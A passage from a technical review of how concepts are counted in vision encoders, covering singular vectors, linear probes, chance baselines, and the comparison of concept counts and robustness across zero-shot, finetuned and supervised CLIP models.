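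These statements are reassuring about which model has the larger count, but less so about which concepts two models share, because a concept can change category without any meaningful change in the models. Suppose the best direction for "wheel" has an AP of 0.91 in a zero-shot model and 0.89 in a supervised one. At a threshold of 0.85 the models share the concept, at 0.9 only the zero-shot model has it, and at 0.95 neither does. A list of concepts found in only one model should therefore give the AP in both models, so that readers can tell small differences from large ones.

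### Why the choice of directions matters

Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of AlexNet's conv5 to find out why single units match concepts. The rotation cut the number of detectors by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. These results support the explanation that training lines concepts up with the units. If most directions in the representation space matched some concept, the count should have stayed about the same.

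Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and the number of detectors fell in both. To check that the rotation had left the information intact, they retrained the upper layers of the places network from scratch, reaching 51.9% accuracy on the original activations and 51.7% on rotated ones. Two networks can thus be almost equally accurate and contain the same information, yet differ fivefold in their number of detectors.

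Differences in training can have a similar effect. Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, clearly reduced the number of detectors in an AlexNet, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. They suspect that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily. Fong and Vedaldi compared single filters with trained combinations of filters in networks that had learned from different tasks. Combinations improved performance two- to fourfold in supervised networks and five- to sixfold in self-supervised ones, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting the sound that accompanies a video frame. Counting single units would therefore miss more of what is encoded in the self-supervised networks than in the supervised ones. The same could happen when comparing caption-trained and label-trained models.

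Singular vectors do not depend on the encoder's units. Rotating the representation and adjusting the head to match would rotate the singular vectors too, so every projection would stay the same. But the singular vectors do depend on the head, which comes from text in a zero-shot model and at least partly from training on ImageNet labels in the other two. Changing only the head would change the singular vectors and could change the concept count, even though every image would keep the same representation. A difference between zero-shot and supervised counts may therefore come partly from the heads.

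Some singular vectors are also poorly determined. When two singular values are almost equal, a tiny change in W can rotate their vectors to almost any angle within the plane they span. Two training runs could then produce nearly the same classifier but different directions to test.

The sign of each singular vector is also arbitrary. Reversing both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves W unchanged, so the software can return either version. This can change AP greatly, because reversing the vector reverses the ranking. PPPNPNNN, which scores 0.95, becomes NNNPNPPP, which scores 0.38. Crabbé and colleagues don't say whether they tried both signs. If they tried only one, their counts may be missing some concepts because the software returned the wrong sign, unless another vector also encoded them. Trying both signs would solve this, but it would give each concept twice as many chances to pass by luck. The problem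 doesn't arise in Network Dissection, which defines a detector by a unit's highest activations.

### Trained linear probes

A trained linear probe doesn't depend on a list of directions, because a researcher fits a new direction to each concept. Rotating the representation doesn't change the results, since applying the same rotation to the fitted direction gives the same scores. The results don't depend on the model's head either, so the same test works for zero-shot, finetuned and supervised models.

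But a probe tests only whether the concept can be read at all. Fong and Vedaldi compared probes with single filters at AlexNet's conv5. A trained combination of filters was at least as accurate as the best single filter for 88% of Broden's concepts when the task was to tell whether an image contained the concept, and for 76% when the task was to outline it.

A combination of filters can put all its weight on one filter, so in principle it should never be less accurate than a single filter. It was sometimes less accurate because it overfitted, learning accidental features of the training images. Of the 133 concepts for which the single filter was more accurate, 103 had at most 20 positive training images, and all but one had fewer than 100. This is a serious limitation for Broden's scenes, which have 38 images on average. A probe with several hundred weights can almost always separate 38 positive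 images from 38 negative ones perfectly, whatever they show. Its score is meaningful only on images it wasn't trained on, and splitting 38 images leaves few for either training or testing.

Fixed directions need less data because they aren't fitted to the concept, but choosing the best of several hundred still uses the labels. Fong and Vedaldi therefore chose the best filter for each concept on one set of images and measured it on another, which Bau and colleagues hadn't done. The same split would also suit singular vectors.

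### Which procedure for which question

The score can be chosen separately from the directions. *Network Dissection* used units, but *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* notes that the same labelling method works for any set of directions. Similarly, AP can score either single units or singular vectors.

| Question | Directions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Do a network's own units match concepts? | single units | IoU, where the layer keeps locations |
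| Do directions that affect the class scores separate images with a concept from images without it? | singular vectors of the head, with both signs | AP on separate images |
| Can a concept be read from the representation at all? | a trained linear probe for each concept | AP or accuracy on separate images |

The trained probe is the best main test of whether training on captions makes an encoder represent more concepts than training on class labels, because it treats every encoder the same way. Singular vectors suit a narrower question about the encoder and its classifier together. A researcher who uses them to compare encoders should first check how much the classifier head contributes. One way is to keep the zero-shot encoder fixed, train a new linear head for it on ImageNet labels, and count the concepts again using that head's singular vectors. If the count moves much of the way towards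 the supervised model's, much of the original difference came from the heads.

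## How many concepts would be counted by chance

Counting concepts with singular vectors involves testing each concept along hundreds of directions and keeping the best result. Even if none of the directions were related to the concept, one might rank its images well by chance. This is most likely for concepts with few images, and the minimum in Broden is ten.

### Ten images and hundreds of directions

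Suppose a concept has 10 positive and 10 negative images, and a direction carries no information about it. All 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 orders of positives and negatives are then equally likely, and some of them have an average precision (AP) of at least 0.9.

AP is the mean of ten precision values, so an order passes if those values add up to at least 9. A positive image with no negatives ranked above it has a precision of 1. The table sorts the passing orders by how many positives have at least one negative above them.

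| Positives with a negative above them | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders that pass | 1 | 10 | 54 | 87 | 61 | 27 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

If only the lowest-ranked positive is out of place, it can have one to ten negatives above it, and all ten orders pass. If the two lowest-ranked positives are out of place, 54 of the 55 possible orders pass. The order that fails has all ten negatives above both positives, which gives an AP of 0.897.

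Of the 184,756 possible orders, 249 pass, so a random direction has about a 0.13% chance of passing. With D independent directions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 249/184,756)^D. That is 50% for 512 directions, 65% for 768, and 74% for 1,000, which is the most directions an ImageNet head can have. Trying both signs of each direction would raise the chance to 75% for 512 directions and 93% for 1,000.

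The risk vanishes quickly as images are added. The figures below are approximate from the second row on.

| Positive images (with equally many negatives) | Chance per direction | Chance with 512 directions | Chance with 1,000 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13% | 50% | 74% |
| 15 | 0.007% | 4% | 7% |
| 20 | 0.0004% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 38 (Broden's average scene) | below one in a billion | below one in a million | below one in a million |

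This is an illustration, not an estimate of the error in any published count. Singular vectors are perpendicular, but the scores along them can be correlated across images, so 512 directions may give fewer than 512 independent chances. The error also depends on how many concepts have only 10 or 15 images, which Broden's published table doesn't show because it gives only the average for each category.

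Small sets also raise the average score of a random ranking, which for large sets equals the share of positives, as *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) shows. For ten positives and ten negatives, *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (2025) implies an average of 0.57 rather than 0.5. *When, Not How Much* (2026), a paper on forecasting rare events, corrects for this by rescaling AP so that a random ranking scores 0 on average and a perfect one scores 1. That correction wouldn't help much here, because the threshold of 0.9 becomes 0.77 for ten positives and 0.80 for very large sets, which is a small difference. The problem comes from taking the best of many rankings, and the correction adjusts only for the average score.

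*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) derives limits on how far a measured score can be from the true one when a researcher searches many concepts for the one that best matches a unit. The same argument applies to searching many directions for one concept. For AUROC (the share of positive–negative pairs ranked in the right order), the formula gives a 95% margin of 0.16 with one candidate and 280 balanced images, the size of an average texture set. With 512 candidates the margin grows to 0.27, and with 512 candidates and only 20 images it is 1.0, which rules out no score. These are worst-case limits, so typical errors are smaller.

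### What luck does to a comparison

Crabbé and colleagues report no chance baseline, and they don't check the winning directions on separate images. They do say that their conclusions also hold at a threshold of 0.95, which is somewhat reassuring. Only 27 of the 184,756 orders pass at that threshold, and the chance that at least one of 512 directions passes by luck falls from 50% to 7%. A difference between models that came mostly from luck should therefore have shrunk a great deal.

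When models have the same number of directions, chance is also more likely to hide a difference between them than to create one. It can add only concepts that would not otherwise be counted, so it usually adds more to the lower count. Suppose 100 concepts have ten images each, and one model encodes 60 of them while another encodes 20. If half of the remaining concepts pass by chance, the counts become 80 and 60, and the gap shrinks from 40 to 20. When the models have different numbers of directions, a concept is more likely to pass by chance in the model with more. If neither model encoded any of the 100 concepts, about 65 would pass in a model with 768 directions and about 50 in a model with 512.

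### Trained probes can fit any labels

A trained linear probe uses only one direction per concept, but training chooses it from all possible directions, so the probe can fit a small set of images whatever they show. With a 512-number representation, it can generally do this for up to 513 images, and an average texture has only 280. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the AP on the training images would be perfect anyway.

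Hewitt and Liang measured this effect in language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these random labels. They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

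| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score equally well on real labels, but the neural network does almost as well on meaningless ones. Testing on sentences outside the training set didn't expose the problem because the same words occur in both sets, and a probe that has memorised words can still score well. Photographs don't normally repeat this way, so a vision probe that has only memorised its training images will fail on new ones.

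*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. The control task may therefore be too unlike the real task for the gap between the two scores to mean much. The objection is weaker for photographs, because a researcher can shuffle the labels of individual images and keep everything else the same.

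### Correcting a count

1. **Set a minimum number of images.** Twenty positives is a reasonable floor for singular vectors, since the chance of a lucky pass is then below 1% even with 1,000 directions.

2. **Shuffle the labels and recount.** Keep each concept's images, assign "positive" and "negative" at random, and repeat the whole procedure, including the search over directions. The average count over perhaps 100 shuffles is the chance baseline. Unlike the formula above, it allows for correlated directions. Subtracting it from the real count would correct too much, because some of the concepts that could pass by luck are ones the model encodes anyway. If a share o of the concepts passes with real labels and a share p with shuffled ones, a better estimate is (o − p)/(1 − p). In the example with 100 concepts, this turns 80 back into 60 and 60 back into 20. The calculation should be done separately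 for concepts with few and many images, since p differs so much between them.

3. **Choose the direction on one half of the images and score it on the other.** With ten positives and ten negatives, each half has five of each. Only 8 of the 252 possible orders then pass, so a meaningless concept gets through 3.2% of the time instead of 50% or more. With twenty positives the figure is 0.13%. The price is that some real concepts fail. When there are only five positives, a single negative in first place reduces an otherwise perfect AP to 0.71.

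4. **Run an untrained network.** Use the same architecture with random weights and count as before. This shows how many concepts pass without any learning.

5. **Resample the images to get an interval.** Yan and colleagues repeatedly draw new sets from the labelled images, with replacement, to see how stable a unit's label is. The same technique gives a range for a concept count. It is safer to resample only the half used for scoring, because repeated images leave fewer distinct ones and make lucky passes easier. For a comparison, score every model on the same resampled images and report the interval for the difference.

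Plain shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else about the photographs, including which dataset they came from. A direction that detects close-ups of surfaces would therefore fail on shuffled labels but still be wrongly counted as detecting "striped".

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models. It probes states from different points in a chain of reasoning, and a state's position alone predicts part of the outcome. One control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. At the layers the paper concentrates on, the real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

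For Broden, the equivalent is to replace the 140 striped images with 140 random images from the textures dataset and keep the same negatives. If this invented concept also passes the test, the source of the photographs was enough to pass it.

### Untrained networks and random directions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for how many it tested. The paper reproduces this mistake with BERT, a language model, using random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted whether it was positive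 better than chance.

A correction for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The greater concern in the paper is effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network. Shuffling the labels can't reveal these effects. A network with random weights still computes its activations from the pixels, and Hermann and Lampinen could read colour perfectly from an untrained ResNet-50. "Pink" might therefore pass easily in an untrained network but almost never with shuffled labels.

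Zhou and colleagues included an AlexNet with random weights among the networks they dissected, so an untrained baseline isn't new to concept counting. Using singular vectors adds a complication, because an untrained network has no trained head to supply the directions. A random head gives random directions, so this baseline changes both the encoder and the directions.

To separate the two, a researcher can keep the trained encoder and randomise only the directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language model activations and compared them with others trained with some parts kept at or near their random starting values. The table gives results for one layer of the model Gemma-2-2B, where each autoencoder had 73,728 units.

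| Test | Fully trained | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Can a language model describe what activates a unit? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Can the single best unit detect a concept? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Does changing units edit one fact and leave others alone? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The middle test is the closest to a concept count, since it picks one unit out of tens of thousands for each concept. Guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that with so many units, some will match a concept by chance, but that is probably only part of the explanation. The language model was fully trained, so its activations contained information about the concepts, and even a random direction can pick up some of it. Training the autoencoders also made a small difference, as the trained ones beat the baselines on this test by a statistically significant margin in 21 of 30 comparisons.

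There is less evidence for vision models. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random autoencoders on CLIP ViT-B/32, but only by looking at the images that activated their units. Some trained units were clearer in two of the four layers, while many in the other two were ambiguous. In contrast, Bau and colleagues found that randomly rotating a layer of AlexNet removed 80% of the detectors. The two results may be compatible, because the autoencoders had nearly 300 times as many units as AlexNet's 256-unit layer, which gives random directions far more chances to match a concept.

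A singular-vector count uses hundreds of directions, which raises the number of chance matches, and a strict threshold, which lowers it, so chance could explain much of the count or very little. Testing this takes little compute, since it only requires replacing the singular vectors with the same number of random perpendicular directions and counting again. If the count hardly changes, the singular vectors have no special connection with the concepts.

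### Variation between retrained copies

None of these checks shows how much a count would change if somebody trained the same model again. Zhou and colleagues trained three more copies of their places AlexNet from different random starting weights. All three reached about 50.0% accuracy and had similar numbers of detectors, counted either as distinct concepts or as all labelled units. The large drop they saw with batch normalisation is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But three copies are too few to tell whether a difference of, say, ten concepts between two networks is due to chance.

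The result also covers only single units in one small architecture. Singular vectors could vary more between runs because some are poorly determined. Crabbé and colleagues use one model for each combination of architecture and training data, so they can't estimate this variation. Retraining CLIP several times would take a lot of compute, but repeating the ten epochs of finetuning would not, and training several supervised models would also be feasible for the smaller backbones.

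This check matters most when differences are small. In Korznikov and colleagues' test of the single best unit, the trained autoencoder beat the best baseline by 0.029, but its score had a standard deviation of 0.026 over three runs.

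## Concept counts for zero-shot, finetuned and supervised models

Crabbé and colleagues counted concepts while trying to explain CLIP's robustness, meaning its unusually small loss of accuracy on sketches, odd viewpoints and other images that differ from ImageNet's. In both versions of their study, they found that zero-shot models encode more of Broden's concepts than supervised models do. In the first version, posted in October 2023, they treated a high count as a sign of robustness. In the revised version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, they attributed it to training on language.

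### The 39 models

The revised study covers 39 models with five backbones: ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14.

| Kind of model | Number | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 16 | OpenAI's own set, YFCC-15M, CC-12M, LAION-400M, LAION-2B or DataComp |
| Finetuned | 16 | one of the sets above, then ImageNet labels |
| Supervised | 4 | ImageNet labels |
| Zero-shot, small scale | 3 | ImageNet-Captions |

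The first 16 models come from OpenCLIP, a public collection. OpenAI never released its training set. The numbers in the other training sets' names are approximate counts of image-text pairs, from 12 million to 2 billion. No backbone was trained on all six sets. The ResNets were trained on OpenAI's set, YFCC-15M or CC-12M, and only the transformers were trained on LAION or DataComp, so the safest comparisons are between models with the same backbone.

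Crabbé and colleagues finetuned all 16 models with the same settings, in batches of 256 images. They trained the supervised ResNets in batches of 1,024 and cut the learning rate tenfold after 30 passes through the data and again after 60. For the supervised transformers, they used existing weights from the torchvision library. They couldn't successfully train a ViT-L/14 from scratch on ImageNet, so that backbone has no supervised model.

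The last three models come from *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), which examined whether captions make CLIP robust. Many of ImageNet's photographs came from Flickr, and Fang and colleagues recovered the original text for 463,622 of them. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 backbone on these image-text pairs. One model learned from titles, another from titles and descriptions, and a third from titles, descriptions and tags.

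### Finetuning lowers the count

The table gives the counts for OpenAI's CLIP models from the first version of the study. It also includes two models from CoCa, a related family trained to write captions as well as match them with images.

| Model | Zero-shot | Finetuned | Supervised, same backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, OpenAI | 507 | 311 | 418 |
| ResNet-101, OpenAI | 489 | 323 | 397 |
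| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 689 | 557 | 559 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 702 | 555 | 635 |
| ViT-B/32, CoCa | 674 | 530 | – |
| ViT-L/14, CoCa | 747 | 629 | – |

The counts range from 26% of Broden's 1,197 concepts for the finetuned ResNet-50 to 62% for the larger CoCa model. Finetuning lowers the count in every row, by 16% to 39%. OpenAI's zero-shot models have 67 to 130 more concepts than the supervised models. Because these gaps are large and the zero-shot model always has the highest count, duplicates in Broden or a few concepts passing by chance are unlikely to explain the pattern.

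More surprisingly, OpenAI's finetuned models have fewer concepts than the supervised ones. The difference is only two concepts for ViT-B/32, but between 74 and 107 for the other backbones. A finetuned model starts with more concepts than a supervised model ends up with and then learns from the same labels for only ten passes, so one might expect it to finish between those two counts.

The missing concepts may still be in the representation. Finetuning changes the classifier as well as the encoder, so "striped" could go uncounted just because it no longer aligns with a singular vector. Crabbé and colleagues didn't train linear probes, which could distinguish a lost concept from one now encoded in a different direction.

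A finetuned model can have more concepts than a supervised one. The ResNet-50 pretrained on YFCC-15M has 602 concepts after finetuning, compared with 418 for the supervised ResNet-50 and 311 for OpenAI's finetuned ResNet-50. All three have the same backbone and learned the same ImageNet labels, and the two finetuned models had identical finetuning settings, so the earlier training on captions must have a lasting effect on the count. That effect can raise or lower it.

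Crabbé and colleagues also looked at which concepts finetuning changes, using the most important direction in each model. They measure a direction's importance by multiplying two numbers: its share of the sum of the classifier's singular values, and the average absolute cosine similarity between the direction and the images' representations. In OpenAI's models, the best-encoded concept along this direction changed as follows:

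| Backbone | Before finetuning | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | knitted | mountain pass |
| ResNet-101 | moon bounce | flight of stairs |
| ViT-B/32 | meshed | tennis court |
| ViT-B/16 | meshed | martial arts gym |

They conclude that finetuning tends to replace general textures with more concrete things. This fits most of their models, but the top concept in some zero-shot models is already concrete, such as "temple" for the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M and "wheat field" for the ResNet-50 trained on CC-12M. The comparison also covers only one direction out of hundreds in each model.

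### Counts don't follow accuracy or robustness

Accurate models tend to do better on unusual images too, so a fair measure of robustness has to allow for ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness does this by comparing a model with others trained on ImageNet. Among those models, accuracy on unusual images is closely related to accuracy on ImageNet, and Crabbé and colleagues fitted this line:

logit(expected accuracy on unusual images) = 0.76 × logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 1.49

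Here logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the unusual images minus the expected accuracy. For example, OpenAI's zero-shot ResNet-50 is 60% accurate on ImageNet. The line predicts 23% accuracy on the unusual images, but the model is 44% accurate, so its effective robustness is 21 percentage points.

The next table applies the formula to four ResNet-50s, using the rounded accuracies that Crabbé and colleagues report.

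| ResNet-50 | Concepts | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on unusual images | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, OpenAI | 507 | 60% | 44% | 21 points |
| Finetuned, OpenAI | 311 | 76% | 43% | 8 points |
| Finetuned, YFCC-15M | 602 | 69% | 30% | 1 point |
| Supervised | 418 | 70% | 30% | 0 points |

The most accurate model has the fewest concepts. The last two models have almost the same accuracy on both kinds of image, but their counts differ by 184. A concept count is therefore a poor indicator of how well a model classifies.

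The concept count is also a weak indicator of robustness. The YFCC-15M model has the most concepts in the table and almost no effective robustness. OpenAI's finetuned model is clearly more robust than the supervised one but has 107 fewer concepts, and it is also more robust with a lower count on the other three backbones. The first version's figures thus already included evidence against its interpretation, which rested mainly on zero-shot models ranking first on both measures.

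ImageNet-Captions provided a more direct test. Fang and colleagues had already found that CLIP models trained on it were no more robust than models trained on class labels for the same photographs. They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more varied training images. Crabbé and colleagues counted concepts in the three ImageNet-Captions models. The two trained without tags had no effective robustness, but their counts were relatively high and comparable to those of some robust zero-shot models. Crabbé and colleagues therefore revised their paper to remove the claim that a high count indicates robustness.

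Another indicator, the presence of outlier features, did pass the test. Crabbé and colleagues use this term for a pattern found in many robust models, where a few numbers in the representation are far larger than the rest. They detect outlier features with kurtosis, a statistic that is about 3 for normally distributed values and much higher when a few values are extreme. Kurtosis was 12.0 and 15.5 for the two zero-shot CoCa models, and finetuning reduced it to 3.6 and 4.6. It was near 3 for the supervised and ImageNet-Captions models. Outlier features are also easier to measure than a concept count because they don't require concept labels.

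#### Blending the weights of two models

One experiment seems to restore the link between concepts and robustness. Crabbé and colleagues blended each zero-shot model with its finetuned version by averaging their weights:

blended weights = (1 − α) × zero-shot weights + α × finetuned weights

Setting α = 0 gives the zero-shot model, and α = 1 gives the finetuned one. For the models first trained on OpenAI's set or LAION, the concept count and effective robustness fell gradually as α increased. For those trained on YFCC-15M and CC-12M, effective robustness peaked at α = 0.4, and the concept count began to fall substantially beyond that value. An appendix to the revised paper still concludes that the count is a good proxy for how a given model's robustness changes.

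This is compatible with the paper's main conclusion. Many properties change together as one model turns into another, and any of them could correlate with robustness. A researcher could perhaps use the concept count to track a single model's robustness during finetuning, but the ResNet-50s above show that it can't rank different models by robustness.

Robustness also depends on the choice of reference dataset. Crabbé and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shi and colleagues that used YFCC-15M as well as ImageNet as the starting point for measuring robustness. On that measure, no model, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others.

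### Do captions raise the count?

The revised paper proposes that training on language enriches a model's representation with human concepts. ImageNet-Captions is the best evidence for this, because its photographs are a subset of ImageNet's. The models trained on its titles, or on its titles and descriptions, used just over a third as many images as the supervised ResNet-50. They reached only 25% and 27% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 70% for the ResNet-50, but encoded more concepts. So a high count doesn't require hundreds of millions of varied web images.

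The model that also learned from tags had a count barely above the supervised model's, although it had the same kind of training on nearly the same photographs, with more text about each one. Training on language is therefore not enough to produce a high count. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that the type and diversity of the text matter, and that tags may be less diverse than titles and descriptions.

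Fang and colleagues' analysis of the text suggests a more specific explanation, which is that adding tags makes the captions more like class labels. The tags contain the name of the image's ImageNet class for 74% of the photographs, compared with 52% for titles and 29% for descriptions. With all three together, the class name appears for 94%. Without tags, it could appear for at most 81%, and only if the title and description never both named the class of the same photograph.

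In one of their examples, a photograph with the ImageNet label "payphone" has the title "A Phone Call at Night" and tags that include "phone", "telephone" and "blackandwhite". The title adds the time of day, while two of the tags mostly repeat the label. If nearly every caption names the main object, an encoder can match many images with their captions by recognising that object, and it gains less from learning anything else. This explanation would fit Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training on one property made others harder to decode, but it is only a guess, since there is just one trained model for each type of caption.

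The supervised ResNet-50 also differs from these models in several ways at once. It was trained on all of ImageNet, with a different loss, and its classifier was trained on labels rather than made from text. The model trained with tags also has a classifier made from text but doesn't have a high count, so such a classifier isn't enough to produce one, though it could still contribute to the high counts of the other two models.

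Fang and colleagues trained two further models that would help to separate these explanations, but neither is among the 39:

- One learned class labels from the ImageNet-Captions photographs and reached 48.7% accuracy on ImageNet. Comparing its count with those of the caption-trained models would remove the difference in images.
- The other was a CLIP model whose captions were only class names in fixed phrases, similar to "A photo of a payphone". It reached 50.5%. It has CLIP's loss and a classifier made from text, but its captions contain no more information than class labels.

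If the second model had as few concepts as the first, the extra information in real captions would likely explain the higher counts. If it had as many as the model trained on titles, the loss or the classifier would be a better explanation.

Even a clear answer would apply only to models trained on fewer than half a million images. None of the study's comparisons at the scale of ordinary CLIP training changes only the captions. OpenAI's and LAION's models, for example, learned from different images as well as different text. Crabbé and colleagues suggest using multimodal models to write several kinds of caption for the same images, which would make it possible to test the effect of captions alone at any scale.

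#### A model that hardly uses language

The first version of the study includes a count for NoCLIP, a model by Fang and colleagues that learned from web images with very little language. They started with an encoder trained on the YFCC-15M images alone using SimCLR, which trains an encoder to recognise two altered copies of the same photograph as a pair. They then labelled 1.7 million of the images by searching the captions for ImageNet class names, and finetuned the encoder on those labels. NoCLIP reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the YFCC-15M captions, and was about as robust.

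Crabbé and colleagues counted 621 concepts in NoCLIP, which Fang and colleagues built on a ViT-B/16. OpenAI's models with the same backbone have 702 concepts before finetuning and 555 after, while the supervised model has 635. NoCLIP's count is close to the supervised model's, as the language explanation predicts. But it also shows that a model can encode more than 600 concepts without learning from full captions, which is more than the finetuned CLIP model encodes.

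The NoCLIP result is inconclusive because the model's last training stage used class labels. Finetuning on labels lowered the CLIP models' concept counts and may have lowered NoCLIP's too. A NoCLIP count from before that stage would be more useful. So would a count for a ViT-B/16 CLIP model trained on the same images with their captions, but the 39 models don't include such a model.

### Other training tasks change the count too

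Zhou and colleagues used Network Dissection to compare networks trained on many different tasks. They counted concepts that match single units, so only the patterns in their counts can be compared with Crabbé and colleagues' results. These patterns show how much a count can vary when the amount of language supervision stays the same.

Networks trained to recognise places had more distinct concepts than networks with the same architecture trained on ImageNet, although both learned from class labels. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is because a scene consists of many objects, so a network that has to recognise a kitchen benefits from detecting stoves and sinks. The images and classes can therefore change the count even when the type of supervision stays the same.

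Finetuning between the two datasets gave a similar result. When Zhou and colleagues finetuned a places network on ImageNet, the number of distinct object concepts slowly fell. When they finetuned an ImageNet network on places, the number fell at first and then kept rising. In each case, about half of the 256 units kept their concept, while others changed completely, including one that went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Neither network had learned from captions, so the drop that Crabbé and colleagues found after finetuning CLIP on ImageNet may have less to do with losing language than with ImageNet itself, whose photographs mostly show one main object.

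Zhou and colleagues also dissected 12 self-supervised networks, nearly all of them AlexNets. Their training tasks included solving jigsaw puzzles, putting video frames in order and adding colour to black-and-white pictures. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors, and all had fewer distinct concepts than an AlexNet trained on place labels. The network trained to add colour, whose inputs had none, developed almost no colour detectors. The one trained to predict sounds developed some object detectors, perhaps because people and cars make recognisable noises.

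In these experiments, the representations of networks with more object detectors also tended to work better for classifying other sets of images. But the supervised and self-supervised networks form two separate clusters in Zhou and colleagues' plots, so the correlation may mostly reflect the gap between the two groups. A ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet did best on at least one of the object datasets, even though it had fewer object detectors than another supervised network, a ResNet-152 trained on images of places.

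Zhou and colleagues did train one network on captions. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, together with a small language model, to caption photographs from COCO, which has five human captions for each image. Many object detectors emerged in the ResNet's last convolutional layer, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that captions carry high-level information about images. This is early evidence that captions can teach a network about objects without class labels. It doesn't show that captions work better than labels, because they didn't train the same network on COCO's object labels for comparison.

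### Adding labels while keeping the images fixed

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of class labels more cleanly in *UniMoCo*. They trained ResNet-50s on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, with labels for 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% or 100% of the images. Their contrastive loss is like CLIP's but matches photographs with each other instead of with captions. An unlabelled photograph is matched only with another altered copy of itself, while a labelled one is also matched with other photographs of the same class.

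They then ran Network Dissection on each model and counted both the distinct concepts and the total number of units that matched any concept. The number of distinct concepts was highest with 10% of the labels and showed no clear trend, while the number of matching units rose steadily with the share of labels. The choice of measure therefore affects whether more labels appear to help.

The two measures can disagree because several units may match the same concept. Dai and colleagues also note that Network Dissection's limit of one label per unit can hide concepts that are harder to detect. They prefer the total because it more closely matched how well the models worked as a starting point for detecting objects in other datasets. The total is a reasonable choice for predicting usefulness, but it doesn't measure how many different concepts a model represents.

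Their results also suggest that the contrastive loss could be part of the reason CLIP has higher counts than supervised models. The model trained with all the labels and a contrastive loss had more matching units than an ordinary supervised model, which learns by predicting the class directly. The model trained with no labels also had more. All of these models learned from the same photographs, without captions. This explanation assumes that the same pattern holds for distinct concepts along singular vectors.

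### DINOv2 and SigLIP

Among more recent encoders, DINOv2 learns from images alone, while SigLIP learns from image-text pairs with a modified version of CLIP's loss. *Sophon* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, trained linear probes on both to identify spatial directions such as left and right. The probes were about 85% accurate for each encoder, matching the best result for CLIP. DINOv2's result suggests that encoders don't need captions to learn this property.

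Spatial direction is only one property, and captions may contain little information about it, since people don't often mention which side of a picture something is on. The information was concentrated in layers 11 to 20, in the middle of the encoders, so a count based only on the final layer, such as Crabbé and colleagues', could underestimate what an encoder represents about spatial direction.

Other properties do seem to depend on the type of training. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for concepts across several models and also identifies units that are active mainly for one of them. The units specific to DINOv2 responded to depth, perspective and geometry, including corners and the top faces of boxes. Those specific to SigLIP responded both to an object and to its printed name, which makes sense for an encoder trained to match images with text. These are selected examples,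 so they don't show how common such differences are.

Broden would miss much of this because it has no labels for printed words or, as Zhou and colleagues note, for "the corner of a room". DINOv2 and SigLIP could therefore have similar Broden counts while differing in exactly the ways expected from their training.

Klotz and colleagues also studied both kinds of encoder, training sparse autoencoders on the representations of a CLIP ViT-L/14 and a DINOv2 ViT-S/14. The CLIP model is much larger, so a difference between their scores couldn't be attributed to captions alone. Their method does include a useful correction for autoencoder size. They subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder from that of the trained one, because even an untrained autoencoder matches the labels better as its number of units grows.

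### How many concepts share a direction

A concept count doesn't show how the concepts are distributed over the directions. Crabbé and colleagues therefore also counted the concepts that pass the threshold along each singular vector and averaged the result over all the directions in a model. They treat this average as a rough measure of polysemanticity, the tendency of one direction to respond to several unrelated things. The averages for the zero-shot ResNet-50s were:

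| Training data | Concepts per direction |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.0 |
| CC-12M | 5.3 |
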